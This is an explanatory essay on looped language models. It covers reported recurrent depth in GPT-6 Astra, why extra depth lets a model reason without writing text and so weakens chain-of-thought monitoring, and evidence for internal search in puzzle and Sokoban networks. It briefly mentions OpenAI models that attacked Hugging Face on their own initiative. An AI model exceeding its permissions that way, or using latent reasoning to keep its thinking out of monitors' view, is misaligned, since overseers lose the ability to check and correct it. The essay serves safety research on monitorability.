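Researchers could study Huginn and Ouro closely because the weights of both are public. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is far more capable, but its design is secret. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth and that the technique makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI then found in its own tests that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI staff say the architecture is not the cause, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether they are right.

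### The report and the replies

Safety researchers were already worried about losing access to models' reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies, argued that developers can check chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. One of its authors was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Later that year, Korbak (2025) named a shift to latent reasoning as one of four threats to this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI.

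The Information published its story on 1 September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the story cited an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The story was more cautious than many of the reactions to it. The Information wrote that the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself, and that the concern was developers who might push the technique further (quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*).

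Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led an investigation into a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'* quotes him as saying that a lack of written reasoning would have greatly undermined that work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

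Pachocki replied on X about four hours after the story appeared. He called the reporting confused and said that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Some critics were relieved, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who called the clarification great news.

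OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which described a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has published the depth comparison and the monitoring results, but not the number of layers or passes in Astra. It also has not clearly confirmed that Astra has a loop. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny it, and that OpenAI responded to a request for more detail by pointing back to his post. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, thinks a loop is highly likely, but adds that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

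Other accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm some use of looping, but Pachocki's post mentions only depth. Korbak wrote that no frontier lab had yet trained a large "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable) language model". Taken literally, this contradicts the story, but he may have meant only models that carry a hidden state from one token to the next.

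OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), left the question open. It reports that "some architectural changes" improve a model's reasoning when it writes no chain of thought, but its summary does not name the changes. OpenAI also does not appear to have described the architecture of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why more depth can mean less writing

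In an ordinary transformer, each layer can read what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, so information moves only upwards through the layers. To reuse a final result in the lowest layers, the model has to write a token and read it back. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can chain together without passing a result through text, however long the reply is.

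Suppose a problem takes 600 dependent steps, and each step needs one layer. A model with 120 layers has to work in five rounds, writing down an intermediate result after each of the first four. With 240 layers, it needs three rounds and two written results. With 600, it can answer without writing anything first. Real models need more text than this, because one step can take several layers and a token carries much less information than the state that produced it. But additional depth still reduces how much a model has to write before answering, which leaves less evidence of its reasoning for a monitor that reads only text.

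This limit is the same whether each layer has its own weights or a loop reuses the same layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a looped model gives no more reason for concern than an ordinary model of equal depth.

The limit disappears if a model passes its final latent state directly to the next token, because unwritten results can then build up over a whole reply. Researchers call this "neuralese". *Full-bandwidth transformer*, an August 2026 experiment described by Raschka, fed the last state back in this way. A base model with a billion weights wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the effect vanished after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. If Astra worked like this, the depth of its computation would grow with the length of its reply, and Pachocki's statement would be false.

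More depth doesn't guarantee that a model will stop needing text, as Huginn's low mathematics scores without written steps showed.

### What a factor of two leaves open

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Pachocki's statement would put Astra's depth between 60 and 240 layers. That range would allow four passes through a 60-layer stack or 240 separate layers, but not 32 passes through the same stack, so the statement rules out very long loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes.

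Sol would also be a more useful comparison than GPT-4, since the decline in monitorability is relative to Sol. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would satisfy the statement, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

Even a modest increase in depth might matter. The UK AI Security Institute measured the longest mathematics problems, by human working time, that Astra can solve without writing anything first. OpenAI says the result suggests that this time horizon has grown about tenfold. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites earlier research on open models in which the time horizon doubled when the number of layers rose by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 2.4 times as many layers.

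We can't infer Astra's depth from this calculation, because the open models differed in more than depth and extra passes probably add less than extra layers. The institute also warned that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training. But the calculation does show why we can't assume a factor of two is negligible.

Greenblatt's main objection was that Pachocki's figure might hold only for the number of passes Astra currently runs. A developer can't easily add layers to a finished model, but it may be able to run a loop for longer. Whether that helps depends on training, since Huginn can use 64 passes while Ouro gets worse beyond four. Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether Astra would perform better with more passes, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether its design made it natural to scale up the loop in later models.

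Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed counting a model as reasoning mainly in text if no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses readable words. He estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400 serial operations per token, so even 250 passes through a model of that size would qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers such limits almost meaningless. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a depth limit must be very low to rule out much, and that hundreds of layers is already too many. The earlier result on graph connectivity, which required very little depth, supports his view. However, that result assumes ideal weights, so tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning are a better guide to the actual risk.

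### Fear of a precedent

Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to help set an industry-wide standard, saying that developers were already in something of a race to the bottom on monitorability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but feared that the number of loops would gradually grow large.

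So far, published research gives developers more reason to loop twice than to loop dozens of times. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved it slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computation. He also discusses *SMELT* (2026), which ran the middle half of a model's layers twice and reduced the width to keep computation per token the same. The researchers then restored the lost weights by adding experts, which are subnetworks that run only for some tokens. They estimate that this design needs 6.8–18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. These results come from models much smaller than Astra, so they don't establish the best number of passes for frontier models.

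### The dispute over the cause

To measure monitorability, OpenAI had a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but remained in a few tests. A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

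Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, rather than to architectural changes or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise.
- They are better at manipulating their own reasoning.
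- Better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The system card's statement about architecture is narrower than Korbak's. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over what its chain of thought looks like, but it makes no such claim about Astra's greater ability to work without one. The two abilities are correlated, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve the ability to work without a chain of thought. Looping could therefore have contributed indirectly, although neither document shows that it did.

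Raschka argues that a more capable model needs less text because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, yet few people worry that Sol is much less interpretable. Astra was much more capable than Sol, scoring 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles against Sol's 7.8%. Greater capability could plausibly explain much of the decline, since most of the gap came from shorter reasoning. But it doesn't explain the tests in which Astra revealed less than Sol at the same length. More computation per token would also shorten the text.

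*astra is hard to monitor* contends that the decline is too large to come from capability alone. Extrapolating from earlier models suggests that Astra would manage problems of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but the test gave about 30 minutes. The test may be contaminated, which weakens this argument. Even if the gap is real, looping is only one possible cause. The essay also mentions accidental training pressure on the chain of thought and pretraining data that describes how AI companies monitor their models.

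The "intelligence" and "architecture" explanations overlap. A loop can make a model better at predicting text for a given number of weights, so it could be one reason pretraining improved.

### A comparison that could separate them

A controlled experiment would train three models on the same data: a shallow one with 60 layers, a looped one that runs 60 layers twice, and a deep one with 120 separate layers. The researchers would adjust the models' width or length of training until all three scored equally well on tasks where they could write out their reasoning. Each model would get the same reinforcement learning, because models learn how much reasoning to write at that stage. The researchers would then compare how much each model could do without writing out its reasoning, and how well a monitor could follow the written reasoning when its length was the same for all three.

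- If only capability matters, all three should be equally easy to monitor.
- If depth matters, the looped and deep models should both be harder to monitor than the shallow one.
- If reusing weights matters in itself, the looped model should differ from the deep one.

A test that needs less compute would vary the number of passes in one trained model. The results would be harder to interpret, because changing the number of passes also changes the model's capability, and training may have prepared the model for only some numbers of passes.

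## What gains from extra iterations show about search

When a model improves with more passes, we learn that the passes do something useful, but not what they do. Getting from there to the claim that the network searches takes five premises:

1. The gain comes from passes at test time, not from training with a loop or from voting among several runs.
2. The states between passes encode candidate answers.
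3. Something inside the network judges those candidates.
4. The network drops candidates because of that judgement.
5. Interventions change the outcome in the way that search predicts.

None of the looped puzzle and language models has good evidence for all five. A small recurrent network that plays Sokoban comes closest.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Effective depth | Gains past the trained number of passes | How single problems improve | Whether harder problems take more passes | What interventions found |
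|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze networks | Grows with the run, up to 20,000 passes | Large | Gradually, roughly as dead ends fill | Yes, with size | The network recovers after losing its state |
| Chain-following networks | 32 layers in the main example | A few more hops | About one hop per pass | Yes, with length | Swapping an intermediate result changes the answer |
| HRM | 384 layers | Some on Sudoku, almost none on ARC | Often suddenly, after a plateau | Unclear | Swapping the high-level state changes a Sudoku answer; deleting a conflict direction does no special harm |
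| TRM | 672 layers | Large in some trained networks, a loss in others | Often suddenly | Yes, on Sudoku | Added noise helps when a program picks among runs |
| Huginn | 132 layers at 32 passes | None to speak of | Token choices settle over about ten passes | Slightly on arithmetic, hardly at all on competition problems | Changing the prompt late in a run still changes the answer |
| Ouro | 96 or 192 layers | Accuracy falls | Most tokens settle at the first pass | Hardly, on average | Swapping a concept changes the answer in a minority of trials |
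| GPT-6 Astra | Within a factor of two of GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None published |

A model's depth doesn't predict the other entries in its row. TRM can still improve after 672 layers, while Huginn has usually stopped improving by 132. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) ran Huginn for up to 256 passes on three tasks. On the only task where it did at all well, it scored 44.8% after 32 passes and 45.1% after 256. The researchers drew no conclusion from these runs because Huginn was too weak at the tasks, but the small gain is consistent with its other scores.

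The figures in the single-problem column measure rather different things, because a Sudoku is one answer with 81 cells, while the Huginn and Ouro figures are averages over single tokens.

### A recurrent agent with better evidence

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used reinforcement learning to train a network with 1.29 million weights to play the game. The network applies its three recurrent layers three times before each move and receives the picture of the level again each time. Making it wait six steps at the start, which adds 54 layers of computation, raised its success rate by 4.7%. Waiting more than 16 steps slightly reduced the benefit. A probe could read the direction in which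 each box would later move, and these plans became longer and more accurate during the wait. When the researchers edited the network's state to change a box's planned direction, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three other directions, at least one edit worked in 82.5% of cases.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited a similar agent's state to make it plan the long one. When the agent was choosing where to walk, it took the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% for edits in random directions. When it was choosing where to push a box, the rates were 56–81% for the targeted edits and 4–32% for the random ones. Bush and colleagues concluded from pictures of plans forming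 that the agent extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and replaces routes that turn out not to work.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced this process to the weights of the 2024 network. Its state consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Certain weights extend a route one square at a time, and others make competing directions suppress each other so that the stronger one remains. If a route hits a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the route, weakening it until a different route can replace it from an earlier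 junction. To test this backtracking, the researchers made the negative values positive in cases from 512 levels. The neighbouring part of the failing route then remained in 85.1% of cases in the channels for long-term plans, and in 48.9% in those for short-term plans. In one level, the agent's plan ran through the wall.

No equivalent of that last experiment exists for the looped puzzle and language models. There, the researchers could read the candidate route, knew where the signal against it came from, and kept the network from dropping the route by reversing that signal. They also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random starts. It is still unclear how much of the 4.7% gain comes from backtracking rather than from finishing a route, and the researchers can't yet explain how the agent switches between boxes.

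The agent's results also show why the number of passes is a poor test for search. Thinking time helped more on levels with longer solutions, but it didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, examined. TRM's halting times rise with the effort a conventional solver needs, yet the evidence that TRM searches is much weaker than the evidence that the agent does.

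### Whether the gain comes from running longer

The maze networks and TRM provide the strongest support for this premise, because the trained networks got more answers right when run for more iterations, without retraining. HRM's results on ARC count against it, because the loop there helps mainly during training. A search inside the loop could therefore explain only a small part of HRM's score.

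*Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a more extreme example. In its Attractor Models, a stack of layers proposes an output and a loop then moves the proposal to a fixed point. By the end of training, the proposals were already so close to the fixed point that the loop barely changed them. Even with no passes through the loop, the model did better than larger ordinary transformers trained without one. In the same comparison, Parcae kept improving until about the eighth pass. When a looped model beats an unlooped one on a benchmark, the gain may therefore come from training with the loop rather than from running it during the test.

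*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested an adapted version of Huginn with fewer passes on each new token than on earlier ones. Huginn stores the states of earlier tokens separately for each pass, and a new token reads the states from the pass it is on. With complete stored states for the earlier tokens, running only the last eight of 32 passes on each new token gave 39.6% accuracy on GSM8K, the same as running all 32. Running only the first eight gave 28.8%. If Huginn used the 32 passes to try out candidates for the next token, skipping the first 24 should have lowered accuracy. However, the model had been trained to work with these passes skipped, and the stored states could contain the results of trial and error at earlier tokens.

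OpenAI hasn't published Astra's scores at different numbers of passes, so nobody outside the company can test even this premise for Astra.

### Whether the states hold candidates

Some digits appear in HRM's grids and then disappear, and in one of Ouro's runs "euro" was prominent before "lira" became the top prediction. These digits and "euro" both look like candidate answers. But in the chain-following networks, researchers found a single current node and no alternatives, although those tasks hardly required any.

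A study of a different type of latent reasoning model shows how misleading such patterns can be. Coconut and CODI feed the vector at the end of the network back in as the next input, so they loop over positions in a sequence rather than over layers. Coconut's developers had it answer questions about routes through a graph. After each fed-back vector, or latent "thought", they measured the probability the model gave to the nodes it might visit next. The probability was spread over several nodes at first and then concentrated on those that led to the target. The developers took this as a sign of breadth-first search, which explores every node one step away, then every node two steps away, and so on.

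*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with two controls. The first followed Coconut's training schedule but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned ones, so no thought could build on the one before, and it still showed the same pattern. The second kept the feedback but sometimes mixed up the order of the training stages, and the pattern reversed. The apparent search therefore seems to come from the training schedule rather than the feedback loop.

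They then removed the thoughts altogether at test time:

| Model | Graph routes | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Same schedule, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Feedback, mixed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut relied little on its thoughts in the graph task, where the search pattern was visible, and heavily on them in arithmetic, where the pattern was absent. Even if removing a thought leaves the answer unchanged, the thought may have had an effect while it was present, since the network may have a second way to reach the answer. Strongly amplifying certain directions within Coconut's thoughts did change some of its answers on the graph task. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a thought's influence varies in strength and that only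 an intervention can measure it.

These models were small, used about six latent steps, and weren't looped in depth, so the study doesn't show that HRM's vanishing digits only look like search. But it suggests a control that the HRM pictures lacked, which is to train an ordinary stack of separate layers on the same Sudokus, with a readout scored every few layers, and look at its intermediate grids. If clashing digits appear and vanish there too, they are probably a by-product of scoring unfinished answers.

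### Whether anything judges the candidates

The halting head in HRM and TRM is the best example of an internal check on whether an answer is correct, since it rarely stops the model on a wrong Sudoku grid. But the next pass never receives the head's estimate of correctness, and no experiment has shown whether the network uses the information behind that estimate.

A language model might use its confidence to judge which token to keep, but in Ouro that confidence becomes a less reliable guide as the loop runs. Olszowiec and colleagues measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy when predicting the text of prompts. For the smaller base Ouro, the gap was 5.7 percentage points at its best pass and 8.7 at the sixth. For the "Thinking" versions, it grew from 13–14 points at the first pass to 18–21 at the last. These figures come from models reading problems rather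 than solving them, and the models ran two more passes than they had in training.

In the Sokoban agent, the same values are used to record a route and to evaluate it. A high value on a square marks it as part of the plan and helps suppress competing plans. This way of evaluating routes differs slightly from the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points of reward for every step, so it should prefer short routes, but the values don't fall as a route gets longer. It normally picks the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the agent with two partly planned routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. The agent chose the longer one. Mismatches of this kind make internal search matter for safety, though this one is harmless.

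### Whether the judgement causes the rejection

Among the puzzle models, InfiLoop comes closest to showing internal search because it learns to score each new candidate, but it kept most of its accuracy when all candidates were weighted equally. Deleting a conflict direction in HRM did not provide evidence of search, and Huginn's corrections to its exam answers could come from further computation alone.

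Researchers have changed the latent states of TRM, Huginn and Ouro in many ways, but they haven't blocked a signal that counts against a particular answer to see whether the model then keeps that answer. Most successful interventions on looped models swap one intermediate result for another. These swaps show that the network uses the result, but a network that calculates step by step without searching would respond in the same way.

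A sharper test on Sudoku would start with a TRM whose readout contains a wrong 4 that clashes with another 4 in its row and vanishes in the next segment. A researcher could remove the clash by changing the other cell's vector so that the cell holds a 7. If the wrong 4 then stays, the clash caused its removal in the original run. That result would still fit refinement, because a loop that only makes a grid more consistent would also keep a digit that no longer breaks a rule. If the network is searching, then when the 4 goes, the digits deduced from it should go too, and the alternatives that had been ruled out should become available again. Something similar happens in the Sokoban agent when a weakened route gives way to a different one at an earlier junction.

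Differences in training may explain why the Sokoban agent learned to do this. It receives rewards when a box reaches a target, which can be many moves after it formed the plan, so training can strengthen a computation that becomes useful only later. Training in HRM and TRM can't directly strengthen a computation in one segment for its usefulness in a later segment.

### Whether settling is already optimisation

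Some researchers would not require a search to have separate candidates. They would say that a loop that settles into a good state has optimised its answer, whether or not it ever compared two candidates. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) makes this case using models trained with at most 16 iterations whose learned dynamics still worked beyond 1,024. It argues that "inference acts as an adaptive search" when a state that has settled more completely also decodes to an answer with fewer errors.

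This is literally true of some loops. Suppose each pass computes

f(h) = h − η · ∇E(h)

where E is a function that scores states, ∇E is its gradient and η is a small step size. The loop is then running gradient descent on E, and its fixed points are the places where E is flat. If E counted broken Sudoku rules in some smooth way, the loop would be minimising errors.

But any loop that settles at one point can be described as minimising something. The toy rule h/2 + 3 settles at 6, and each pass cuts (h − 6)² to a quarter. Because this function is defined using the final answer, 6, calling the loop an optimiser only restates that it settles there. Ren and Liu make the related point that any function HRM minimises can't depend on the correct solution, because the model never receives it. The distance between h and f(h), the result of the next pass, meets that condition. In the toy loop it falls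 from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75, but it would fall in the same way if the loop were settling on a wrong answer.

The way a loop moves near a solution is some evidence of whether it follows a gradient. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) found alternating and spiralling motion near solutions in HRM and a related model. When the researchers disturbed the oscillation, the change in settling time closely matched their predictions. Gradient descent can alternate, because it overshoots from side to side if its steps are too large. But the plain version described above can't spiral near a minimum of E. The matrix that describes one step there is symmetric, so it can stretch, shrink or flip a disturbance along fixed directions but can't rotate it. Gradient descent with momentum can spiral, so the spirals rule out only the plain version.

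lukstafi, in *The Given and the Found*, separates three things that are easy to confuse: the condition that an answer must meet, the landscape of stable states that training produces, and the path that a particular run takes through that landscape, including any restarts. lukstafi calls the path the search. Under the stricter definition, restarts count if something chooses between their results. A single path, such as the ordinary run in the framework of Corbett and colleagues, has no rival to beat.

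This dispute is partly about the word "search" and partly an empirical question about E. A loop that lowered an internal count of broken rules would have a standard for good answers even if it never held two candidates at once, and for safety, having that standard matters more than comparing candidates. But a loop might instead settle because training made right answers stable, in which case it need not have such a standard. HRM's spurious fixed points are consistent with both explanations.

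### Whether search could be spread out

These experiments may have failed to find search because it is spread across many features. Candidates could overlap in the same vectors, and the model could judge them through many small influences that probes can't detect individually.

The history of the Sokoban agent supports this reply. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and didn't find one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent didn't search by comparing plans. A year later, members of the same team found the comparison in the channels that hold the plans, spread over many squares and several layers. They had missed it earlier because they were looking for a separate score. The failure to disrupt HRM by deleting one conflict direction could be misleading for the same reason.

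Still, the spread-out mechanism in Sokoban could be tested. Removing the weights that let directions suppress each other should have left two equally good routes active together, and it did. A claim of spread-out search in HRM needs a similarly testable prediction. Otherwise, any deletion experiment that fails to find search can be explained away.

A method from Aswal and colleagues could help. Instead of choosing a direction because a probe can read something from it, they collected the directions in which a small change to a latent thought most affected the model's error. If the columns of a matrix B hold those directions, each perpendicular to the others and of length 1, then replacing h with

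h − BBᵀh

deletes all of them at once. On arithmetic, this lowered accuracy in every model they tested, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. In HRM, it would probably damage ordinary deduction as well. Researchers would therefore have to find the directions that matter most on Sudokus that need trial and error, delete them, and compare the loss there with the loss on Sudokus that simple rules can solve. If HRM searches, the puzzles that need trial and error should suffer much more.
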